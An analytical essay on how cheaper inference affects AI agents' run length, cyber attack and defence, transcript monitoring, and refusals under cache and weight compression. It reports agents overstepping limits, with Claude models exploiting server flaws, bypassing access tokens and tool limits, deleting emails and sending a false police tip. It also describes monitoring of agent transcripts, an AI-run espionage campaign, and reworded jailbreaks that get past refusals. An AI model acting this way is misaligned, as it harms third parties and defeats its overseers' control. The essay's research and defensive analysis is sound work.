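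Anthropic's timings come closest to a test of whether price limits how long agents run. The longest stretches of work grew smoothly through the autumn of 2025, without a jump when a new model came out. This includes Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November at a third of the previous Opus model's price per token. The smooth growth is weak evidence against a price effect, which might have caused a visible change around then. It is only weak evidence because users may take weeks to adjust, not all of them were using Opus, and those on flat subscriptions don't pay by the token. Anthropic takes the smooth growth as a sign that better models don't fully explain the longer runs, and suggests that users were also coming to trust the tool and trying more ambitious tasks.

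The company's own staff are a useful comparison because they presumably don't pay for their tokens themselves, so they have little personal reason to respond to the price. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* gives a similar account of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Cognition started from the idea that agents should run in the cloud for hours at a time, but in its first year the models weren't good enough. It later came to trust Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, even though cached input cost four times as much with Fable 5 as it does with its successor. This is a customer story on the seller's website, so its praise may be overstated. Even so, price was probably not the main obstacle, since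 Cognition started leaving agents to run overnight with an expensive model.

On this evidence, better models and growing trust explain the longer runs better than falling prices do. But cheap inference may still have been necessary. If the Fermat agents had used tokens in the same proportions as the 200-turn example, their run would have cost about $1.5 million at Fable 5.1's prices with prompt caching and over $30 million without it. Agents that write proofs probably produce more output per step, which would narrow the gap. Few organisations would pay the higher amount to check a theorem that mathematicians already accept, however capable the model was. An efficiency method can therefore make a project affordable years before any agent is good enough to attempt it, and usage records would show no response to the lower price in the meantime.

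### Reliability over longer tasks

If price isn't the main limit, the likeliest alternative is that long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. In 2025 Ord proposed a simple model of this, based on METR's data. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then falls by half over each fixed length of task, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms over each half-life:

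chance of success = 2^(−t ÷ h)

As in METR's formula, t is the task's length and h is the time horizon. For an agent with a horizon of 40 hours, about the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, the formula gives a 90% chance of success on a task that would take a person about six hours. For a 99% chance, the task can take a person no longer than 35 minutes. An organisation that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred would therefore leave this agent alone only with fairly short tasks, even though its horizon is a full working week.

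The same agent would correctly finish a 400-hour task about once in 1,024 attempts. If each attempt became four times cheaper, one success would still cost as much as 256 attempts at the old price. But if the task could be divided into 100 four-hour parts, each followed by a reliable automatic check, the agent would have a 93% chance of completing each part. By repeating the parts that failed, it would finish the task in about 107 short attempts.

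This helps to explain why mathematical proofs are so common among the longest runs. Lean checks each theorem automatically, so an error doesn't have to ruin the days of work that follow it. Lower prices help more here than in most settings, because a failed attempt wastes only tokens, not anyone's time. Many other long tasks have no such check. For example, software can't reliably assess a legal strategy or a redesigned product halfway through the work.

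Ord's model is a simplification. Agents can notice and repair some of their own mistakes, which would make long tasks easier than the formula implies, while a cluttered or badly compacted history could make failure more likely in later hours than in earlier ones. The model also fits poorly with Fithian's finding that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, since the formula predicts that an agent with a 40-hour horizon would fail about fifteen times as often on the 30-minute tasks. The exact percentages may therefore be wrong, but unattended work requires a high success rate, which would still restrict an agent to tasks much shorter than its horizon.

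### Checking, permissions and trust

Even a reliable agent may have to wait for a person to approve its actions. Approving 300 actions at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes, which is a strong reason to switch to automatic approval whatever the tokens cost. Reviewing the finished work can cost even more, as the earlier calculation for accepted results showed.

The reasons for pauses in Claude Code show other obstacles to longer runs. When Claude stopped before finishing, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped because it lacked credentials or access in another 12% of cases, and to get approval or confirmation in 11%. People interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). A cheaper cache would not provide missing credentials or determine what the user wants. Efficiency methods are more likely to help with the 17%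 of interruptions that happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, although Anthropic does not report how many of those were about speed alone.

Agents also stop more often when the work gets harder. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. These questions shorten unattended runs, which is justified if the questions are needed. Anthropic cautions that some may be unnecessary and that Claude may also fail to stop when it should.

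Trust is harder to measure, and it can fall as well as rise. One agent deleted emails from its user's inbox after losing an instruction to ask first. After an incident like that, a user may well turn the approval prompts back on. Over time, trust should depend on how often agents do something unwanted and how soon anyone finds out.

### Finding out what agents did

A developer with full access to its own records can take months to find out what its models have done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions by Claude models on real websites and servers. In some cases a model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a fee or an access token to reach data. In others it submitted a sensitive form, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits on a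 tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. This is a particular problem for long runs, because an agent that gave up at every obstacle could never run overnight. Developers therefore have a reason to encourage the same tendency that leads agents to work around restrictions.

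Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the company told the police on 7 October. The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and called the delay "unacceptable". They had not noticed anything themselves, so without Anthropic's review the tip might have stayed unexplained.

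The case doesn't show that low cost causes such behaviour. Haiku is a small, inexpensive model, and low prices make it easier to run automated tests in bulk, but developers test their expensive models in bulk as well. Anthropic responded by shutting down the testing process and adding a validation step, which addresses the design of the test. The case isn't evidence about long runs either, since filling in a form takes only a few steps. It also doesn't show how common these actions are. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected.

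The case is better evidence about the capacity to review what agents have done. The form submission surfaced during a search that began in July and that Anthropic gradually widened to more records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a related search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and led to three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

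The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that matched. The search found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the 9.2 million and about 4,000 years to read all 481 million. Only automated review can work at this scale, and cheaper inference makes it more affordable.

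However, lower prices would not necessarily have helped Anthropic find the fourth incident sooner. Anthropic came across the missing transcripts in August, while gathering records to share with METR. The first scan missed the incident because it did not include those transcripts, so a cheaper or more thorough reading of the 141,000 it did cover would not have helped.

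## Whether cheaper runs help attackers or defenders more

When long agent runs get cheaper, they do so for both criminals and security teams. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of getting more out of each dollar of computing. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys better performance, so people who could already afford the old level move on to a higher one.

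Pilz and colleagues consider a large AI company, a smaller firm and an individual, each of whom keeps spending the same amount. The company reaches a new capability first, and by the time the firm and then the individual reach it, the company has something better. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread in the same order, which gives the leaders some time to prepare defences. The lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, because the others keep catching up.

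They discuss training, which is very expensive; GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. Running an agent costs a few dollars, and anyone with an account can use a model that somebody else trained. The access effect is therefore weaker for a single run, which most people can already afford, and stronger for work that takes thousands of runs.

Suppose an agent's success rate rises by the same number of percentage points each time its token budget doubles. A fourfold price cut then lets everyone double their token budget twice more for the same money, whether they spend $100 or $1 million. The bigger spender keeps the same lead until its success rate approaches 100%, after which the smaller spender catches up.

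### When cost holds an attacker back

Cost limits misuse that needs many attempts, a long search or continuous operation. Suppose an attack run costs $160 and one run in a hundred succeeds. Each success then costs $16,000 on average, so only targets worth more than that are profitable. A fourfold price cut lowers the threshold to $4,000, which would make many smaller victims profitable to attack.

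Other expenses weaken this effect. If every attempt also takes $500 of somebody's time, the cost of a success falls only from $66,000 to $54,000.

Price matters even less when something else is the limit. If a security team shuts an attacker out after ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success in this example is 10%, whatever each attempt costs. If the model can't do the job at all, extra runs cost money without helping.

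### Larger token budgets on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how agents' success at breaking into simulated systems changes with their token budget. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction. Success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. Raising the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens let agents solve roughly another 8% of the tasks.

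The average run at that limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At those prices, cheaper runs would make little difference to an attacker with one target.

AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, relates token budgets to time horizons, defined here as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. If the horizon grows steadily between those two points, a fourfold price cut would make it about 2.5 times as long for the same money. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months at a fixed budget, so the price cut would be equivalent to around six months of model progress. Newer models have since exceeded that trend, so the equivalent period is now shorter.

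Extra tokens help more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven benchmarks. All ten models that attempted a set of short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, while every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens on a set of medical questions. AISI suggests that agents gain most where they can check their own work, and an agent can easily check whether a break-in has worked. Agents in the cyber tests also received confirmation when they succeeded, as a real attacker often would.

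Larger token budgets can partly replace human skill. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a simulated company network and a simulated industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the person running the agent.

The newest results are from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. The times and costs below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

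| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At the $120 an hour that Ord used for human work, $168 buys less than an hour and a half of a person's time.

The success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra because the model was better. Price may have contributed to the later fall in cost from $429 to $168, since GPT-6.2 Astra's list price is 60% lower for cached input and 20% lower for fresh input and output. But the median time also fell by 64%, which a price cut can't explain. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found something similar one generation earlier. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's,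 even at the same price per token.

These tests lacked two of the limits that a real attacker faces. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. On Irregular's tests with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges.

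### Misuse that developers have reported

The best-known case of largely autonomous misuse is a spying campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The attackers used Claude Code to automate 80% to 90% of the work of breaking in and targeted about 30 organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

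The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) adds that the operation was well resourced, that only some of the intrusions succeeded, and that Anthropic banned the accounts. A state-backed group could presumably have paid several times as much for tokens. The group lost access because Anthropic detected it, and cheaper tokens would not have changed that.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. In another, Chinese undergraduates ran what CyberScoop calls an "exploit foundry". According to CyberScoop, the report finds that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. The undergraduates are the closest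 example of the access effect, since they probably had less money and experience than a state agency, but lower skill requirements could explain their case just as well as lower prices could.

Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found that attackers were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations and that attacks were becoming more autonomous. It chose those accounts because it had enough detail to assess them, so they may not be typical, and it sees only what happens on its own service. These reports of misuse are good evidence that agents now do much of the work in some real attacks, but none of them establishes what the attackers' runs cost or whether anyone gave up for lack of money, so they are weak evidence about the effect of price.

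### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders can get the same gains from cheaper runs. When AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, every model found something worth fixing, and AISI expects the models would find more with larger token budgets. Defenders can also start with source code and system records that outsiders lack.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, compared how extra spending affects results in two kinds of security work: a set of 39 puzzles in which an agent has to break into something, and an investigation of recorded attacks with 31 questions about what the attackers had done. The table shows the scores for a limit of $0.80 per attempt and for the full limit of $2.10.

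| Model | Break-in puzzles | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

The extra money helped the first two models much more with breaking in than with the investigation. Kassianik and colleagues explain that it let agents recover from false starts on the puzzles, while in the investigation it often paid for more searching after the agent had missed the key clue. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit again, to $4.20, raised its investigation score by only 0.9 points.

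GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, partly because it had already solved nearly all the puzzles cheaply. The investigation is also an old public exercise, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored at least 50% on it without access to any of the data, probably because the answers had appeared in their training. Defenders also need break-in skills, to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. The results are therefore better evidence about the two types of task than about attackers and defenders.

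A flaw that a defender finds remains dangerous until somebody repairs it, and there are signs that extra tokens help less with repairs than with attacks. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, nearly doubling the budget for ordinary software engineering problems, from 16 to 30 million tokens, raised the success rate by only 0.3 percentage points. These problems were not security repairs, and 16 million tokens is already a large budget, but the models had nearly stopped improving on them at a budget where they were still improving at attacks.

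A repair also has to reach every machine that runs the software. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. Cheaper tokens don't provide the staff to test and install fixes that quickly. If a team can repair 20 flaws a month and cheaper searching raises its findings from 20 to 80 a month, its backlog grows by 60 every month.

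A simple model shows how much repair matters. Suppose a program has ten flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. Both sides have the same budget and the same chance of finding each flaw, and the defender searches first. The table gives the chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Defender repairs everything it finds | Defender repairs a third of what it finds |
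|---|---|---|
| 30% | 91% | 96% |
| 60% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9% | Over 99.9% |

If the defender repairs everything it finds, better searching helps the attacker slightly at first and then helps the defender a great deal. If the defender repairs only a third of what it finds, every improvement in searching helps the attacker. The same price cut for both sides can therefore make a well-staffed organisation safer and make one that is slow to repair flaws less safe.

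In this model, the two sides search independently. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first and repairs quickly. A team that can't repair everything would start with the most dangerous flaws, so the right-hand column is probably too pessimistic.

### Reviewing complete transcripts

Developers also use AI to check what other agents have done. OpenAI says its safeguards for internal use of GPT-6 Astra include monitoring complete agent runs, along with the model's written reasoning. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute added real-time monitoring after an incident it had reported in August, in which agents under test acted against real people.

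How much a price cut helps a reviewer depends on when the review happens. The 200-turn run in the earlier calculation produces a 210,000-token transcript. A reviewer who waits until the end reads the transcript once, at the price of fresh input. A monitor that checks every action against the whole transcript rereads it 200 times, as the agent does, mostly at the cached price. The table uses Anthropic's list prices before and after the fourfold cut for cached input, and assumes the reviewer uses the same model as the agent and writes very little.

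| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's run | $26 | $10 |
| One review at the end | $2.10 | $2.10 |
| A check after every action | $24 | $8 |

The price cut did not make the final review cheaper, so the review's share of the run's cost rose from 8% to 21%. It did make continuous monitoring about two-thirds cheaper, and only continuous monitoring can stop a harmful action before it happens. Methods that make it cheaper to reread a long context therefore help the monitor almost as much as they help the agent.

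Final reviews cost little each, but the total is large when there are millions of transcripts. In its search for past incidents, Anthropic had Claude review only 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts. If the average transcript had 50,000 tokens, reading the 9.2 million would cost $3.7 million at Fable 5.2's list price for fresh input, and reading all 481 million would cost $192 million. At a quarter of that price, reading them all would cost $48 million, so a developer could afford to review many more of them.

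People then have to check what the reviewer flags. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, there would be 92,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person more than seven years of full-time work. Human attention therefore limits transcript review much as it limits repairs.

### Models that run without monitoring

When developers release a model's weights, anyone can run the model on private hardware, where no outside monitor sees the work and the developer has no transcripts to review. Pilz and colleagues point out that such a release is irreversible.

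An attacker who switches to an open-weight model may not lose much. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none of its 117 attempts at the break-in puzzles. It solved 86.4% of them at $1.45 per success, while GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at $1.16. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. Even if these two models are more capable than DeepSeek, they can be less useful to an attacker because they refuse to help.

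Refusals also affect defenders, who often make the same requests as attackers. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzles rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Other things may have changed between the two tests, but the size of the rise suggests that verification can restore most of the performance that legitimate users lose to refusals. When OpenAI cut prices with GPT-6.2 Astra, it also tightened the cyber safeguards, which it says may hold back some security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). A defender without special access may therefore get a cheaper but less helpful model, while efficiency methods for open-weight models lower an attacker's costs without adding controls.

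Private hardware limits what an attacker gains. Zhang and colleagues' timings showed that some cache-saving methods speed up a busy server far more than a machine handling a few requests. An attacker could instead rent an open-weight model from a large host, but that host might keep logs or block the account. Open weights also help defenders, particularly those who can't send confidential records to an outside company.

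Cheaper runs probably favour attackers where victims are small, numerous and slow to install patches. They favour defenders who can act on what they find, and developers who hold complete records of what their agents did. Defenders also have a head start, because developers can use a new model for defence before attackers have anything comparable. Lower prices can shorten that head start by letting attackers make up for a weaker model with longer runs. By the rough estimate from AISI's figures, a fourfold price cut could shorten it by up to six months, if cost was what held attackers back.

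## Experiments on refusals after compression

Claude Fable 5 refused every break-in puzzle that Kassianik and colleagues gave it. Such refusals depend on the model's weights and on the keys and values it computes from the request, and a host can compress both. If compression makes a model answer requests it used to refuse, the cheaper deployment is less safe even with the same filters around it. Nearly all the published tests of this effect use open-weight models, because outsiders can't change how a commercial host stores the keys and values.

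### Storing the cache with fewer bits

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. About 1,100 were requests that a model should refuse. The rest tested whether models follow formatting instructions and answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. The researchers rounded the cached keys and values to fewer bits and left the weights unchanged. A separate model labelled each reply as a refusal or compliance, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 200.

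Their main measure is the share of refusals that flip:

flip rate = requests refused before compression but answered after it ÷ requests refused before compression

They compared this with perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Engineers often use perplexity to check that compression hasn't damaged the model. The table gives results for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

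| Model | Refused at 16 bits | Flipped at 4 bits | Flipped at 2 bits | Perplexity, 16 bits → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 90.3% | 80.2% | 6.52 → 44,985 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 15.2% | 80.2% | 5.22 → 5.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 3.7% | 85.5% | 6.86 → 7.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 0.8% | 58.1% | 6.43 → 7.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 91.8% | 7.73 → 7.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 0.2% | 98.4% | 3.71 → 4.09 |

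Most models kept nearly all their refusals at 4 bits, and every model lost at least half of them at 2 bits. Xu and colleagues conclude that no single number of bits is safe for all models. They call the loss silent because Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

Compression mostly changed which requests Mistral refused, and only slightly reduced how many. The compressed model answered 50 requests that the original had refused (the 15.2%), but it also refused 44 that the original had answered, so its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. Someone who can try both versions has a better chance of getting an answer to a particular request, but compression didn't make the model much more willing to help with harmful requests in general. It would be useful to compare these changes with the number of refusals that flip when the uncompressed model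 answers the same prompts twice with some randomness, since a model that refuses only 63% of the time probably has many borderline cases.

Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 99% to 10% at 4 bits. But its perplexity was 44,985, so it could barely predict text, and any quality check would have caught the problem. The same model appeared to refuse 97% of harmless questions, up from 5%. Together, these results suggest that much of the output made little sense and that the classifier couldn't sort it reliably. However, human reviewers, who were told to count garbled text as refusal, found almost the same flip rate as the classifier did, which is hard to reconcile with the perplexity.

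In the AdvBench results at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, the overall refusal rate fell by no more than 3.4 percentage points wherever perplexity rose by less than 5%. Perplexity is therefore a better warning of large losses in these tests than the word "silent" implies, but it misses smaller losses and doesn't show which requests change between refusal and compliance.

### One 8-bit format in a real server

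A smaller test provides the strongest evidence that this could happen in ordinary service. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with 100 of the harmful requests. The model refused 99 of them with a 16-bit cache and 69 with an 8-bit format called e5m2, a flip rate of 30.3%. The flip rate was 7.1% with another 8-bit format, e4m3, and 0.2% in the researchers' simulation of evenly spaced 8-bit storage.

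The e5m2 and e4m3 floating-point formats divide their eight bits differently, and both space their levels more widely as numbers get larger. Between 32 and 64, e5m2 can store only 32, 40, 48, 56 and 64, so rounding can move a value by up to 4. The e4m3 format has twice as many levels in that range. If evenly spaced 8-bit storage has to cover a range of 100, its steps are about 0.4 apart, and rounding moves a value by at most 0.2. A host that reports only that it uses "8-bit caches" has therefore not given enough information to judge the effect on refusals.

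Xu and colleagues ran only one of their eleven models, Qwen-2.5-7B, in vLLM. It was the most fragile of the eleven in the simulations, so the other ten might do much better. In the conference listing, they call cache quantisation a production default in vLLM and two similar programs. But in their vLLM test, the automatic setting kept the cache at 16 bits, and a host would have to choose an 8-bit format.

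### How large numbers erase small ones

Each position in a key's list of numbers is called a channel. In most models, a few channels hold much larger numbers than the rest, which causes problems when all the channels share one scale.

Suppose a key has four channels, with the values 60, −40, 0.7 and −0.5, and the model relies on the last two to recognise a request it should refuse. Four bits allow 16 levels. If these are spread evenly from −40 to 60, they are 6.67 apart, so 0.7 and −0.5 are both rounded to 0, while 60 and −40 are stored exactly. If each channel has its own scale, and the small channels range from −1 to 1, their levels are 0.13 apart and both small values are stored with only small errors.

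| Storage | Gap between levels | 0.7 becomes | −0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, shared scale | 0.39 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
| 4 bits, shared scale | 6.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 bits, separate scales | 0.13 | 0.73 | −0.47 |

Perplexity can stay almost the same because predicting ordinary text uses all the channels, and the largest ones are intact. Xu and colleagues write that the features behind refusal are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the representation as a whole. They inferred that range from how weak those features would have to be to explain the gap between perplexity and refusals, so it is closer to an assumption that fits the data than to a measurement.

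Their diagnosis starts by quantising one layer at a time to find where refusals are most sensitive. It then compares the flip rate in that layer under a shared scale and under separate scales:

per-channel reduction = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales ÷ flip rate with a shared scale)

For Gemma-2-9B the result was 100%, though this is based on only about three flipped requests. It suggests that refusal depends on small channels that the large ones had drowned out. For Qwen-2.5-7B the result was 54.5%. Xu and colleagues infer that Qwen's refusals partly depend on the large channels, which separate scales can't help as much. This would also fit the vLLM result, since e5m2 rounds large numbers most coarsely.

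If the diagnosis shows that separate scales help, the host repairs the problem by giving each group of 64 channels its own scale. Otherwise, it keeps the most sensitive layers at 16 bits.

| Model | Cache bits | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% | First 2 of 28 layers at 16 bits |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | 2.7% | Groups of 64 channels |
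| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% | 7.6% | Groups of 64 channels |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | 6.9% | First 15 of 32 layers at 16 bits |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | 7.3% | Groups of 64 channels |

Repair recovers up to 97.8% of the lost refusals without retraining, and diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of chip time per model. One repair, grouped scales, needs only about 3% more memory. The other, which stores some layers at 16 bits, needs more memory than Xu and colleagues report. Their figure for Qwen is 7%, which is the two repaired layers' share of all the layers. But each of those layers grows from 4 bits to 16, so the whole cache grows by about 21%. By the same calculation, the repair for Phi-3.5-mini triples the size of a 3-bit cache, which removes most of the reason for compressing it.

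Some hosts may already have part of the repair, because KIVI, the reference method for cache quantisation, gives each key channel its own scale. In Xu and colleagues' tests, KIVI cut Qwen's flip rate at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8% and Gemma's at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.9%, and it never increased the flip rate. It was much less effective for DeepSeek-7B at 2 bits, where 66% of refusals still flipped even though the diagnosis had predicted that separate scales would work well. The diagnosis is therefore a better guide to which repair to try than to how well that repair will work.

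### Refusals in different words

Evidence on how eviction affects refusals depends heavily on how researchers identify a refusal. The simplest method is to search each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a trained classifier that reads both the request and the reply.

In one experiment, researchers put 2,048 tokens of neutral filler between a system message and a harmful request, then deleted most of the cache, keeping the first four tokens and the last 30%. Across 200 requests to Qwen2.5-3B, the refusal rate measured by keyword matching fell from 98.0% to 80.5%. The rate measured by a classifier was 99.0% before the deletion and 99.5% after, and a third automatic judge agreed with the classifier. People then read 56 replies on which the keywords and the classifier disagreed,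 and sided with the classifier on 53. In 51 cases, the model had declined without using any of the stock phrases that the keyword method looks for.

A company that monitored this deployment by keywords would wrongly conclude that safety had collapsed. It could also make the opposite error by counting a reply as a refusal when it opens with an apology but then gives the answer.

The gap between the two scores depended on the setup:

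| Setting | Keyword refusals | Classifier refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 2,048 tokens of filler | 98.0% → 80.5% | 99.0% → 99.5% |
| Same, with SnapKV choosing what to keep | 98.0% → 98.0% | 99.0% → 99.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, with 4-bit weights | 96.0% → 39.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, official HarmBench requests | 91.0% → 86.5% | 97.0% → 92.5% |

SnapKV is an eviction method that uses attention to choose which earlier tokens to keep. Without filler, the keyword count didn't fall, and with 512 tokens of filler it fell by only 3 points. Removing the system message made little difference, so the loss of written safety instructions can't explain the change in wording.

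The last row is the exception because the classifier also found fewer refusals there. That row uses HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, while the first three use a different list in a similar style. The fall of 4.5 points is nine requests out of 200. By the usual statistical test, chance would produce a difference this large about 3.5% of the time. But Chen and colleagues compared nine settings, and with nine independent tests the chance of at least one such result is about 27%. The loss may be real, but a larger test is needed to confirm it.

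Their setup also favoured the model by placing the harmful request at the end of the text, inside the 30% that the host kept, so the model could still read all of it. An eviction method that deletes part of the request could have a different effect.

### Eviction that removes part of the request

In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao tested that case with FastKV, which uses attention to choose a quarter of the tokens to pass on to the later layers. They measured how often Llama-3.1-8B answered harmful requests that a language model had reworded to get past its refusals. When Llama itself did the rewording, the rate rose from 44.0% with the full cache to 50.6% with FastKV. When a Mistral model did it, the rate rose from 29.9% to 63.2%. All four rates are averages over ten runs.

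Ni and Lao explain that the reworded text attracts attention, so the harmful words rank low and FastKV drops them. The later layers then have too little evidence that the request should be refused.

Their repair uses a "harm anchor", the difference between the average key of harmful requests and that of similar harmless ones. The more a token's key points in that direction, the more the method lowers the token's ranking. It protects the first four tokens and the 30% with the highest attention. With a moderate penalty, the success rate fell from 68% to 13%, while the average score on sixteen long-text tasks fell from 47.6 to 46.6. A penalty thirty times stronger raised the success rate to 78%, which is worse than with no repair.

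This repair is hard to reconcile with the explanation. If the model stops refusing because FastKV drops the harmful words, a rule that drops more of them should reduce refusals further. Perhaps the rule removes so much of the request that nothing harmful is left to answer. RobustKV, an earlier defence, works in roughly this way by deleting the tokens that receive the least attention. Ni and Lao also observed that a model may fall back on stock safety phrases unrelated to the question when it has lost much of the request.

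They counted refusals by keywords, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities. Some of the "successful" attacks under FastKV may be refusals that didn't contain the keywords, and some of the refusals after the repair may be stock phrases from a model that could no longer interpret the user's request. Both the problem and the effect of the repair might look smaller if Chen and colleagues' classifier scored the same replies.

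Other studies have had mixed results. Ni and Lao cite the RobustKV team's finding that SnapKV barely changes the success rate of such attacks. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Gupta found a "safety tax" from eviction and reduced it by never evicting the safety policy's tokens. Eviction can also weaken the system prompt. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that some instructions degrade faster than others.

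### Compressing the weights

Weight quantisation can affect refusals more directly, because it changes the trained model itself. The clearest losses are in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which covers six models of up to about 7 billion parameters and 51 combinations of model and format. Kadadekar looked for cases in which output quality changed by no more than 2 percentage points while refusals fell by at least 10.

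Seven of the eleven versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common ways to store weights at 4 bits, met that description. The losses were largest in the smallest models:

| Model | Change in refusals with AWQ | Change in refusals with GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −62 points | −68 points |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −23 points | −21 points |
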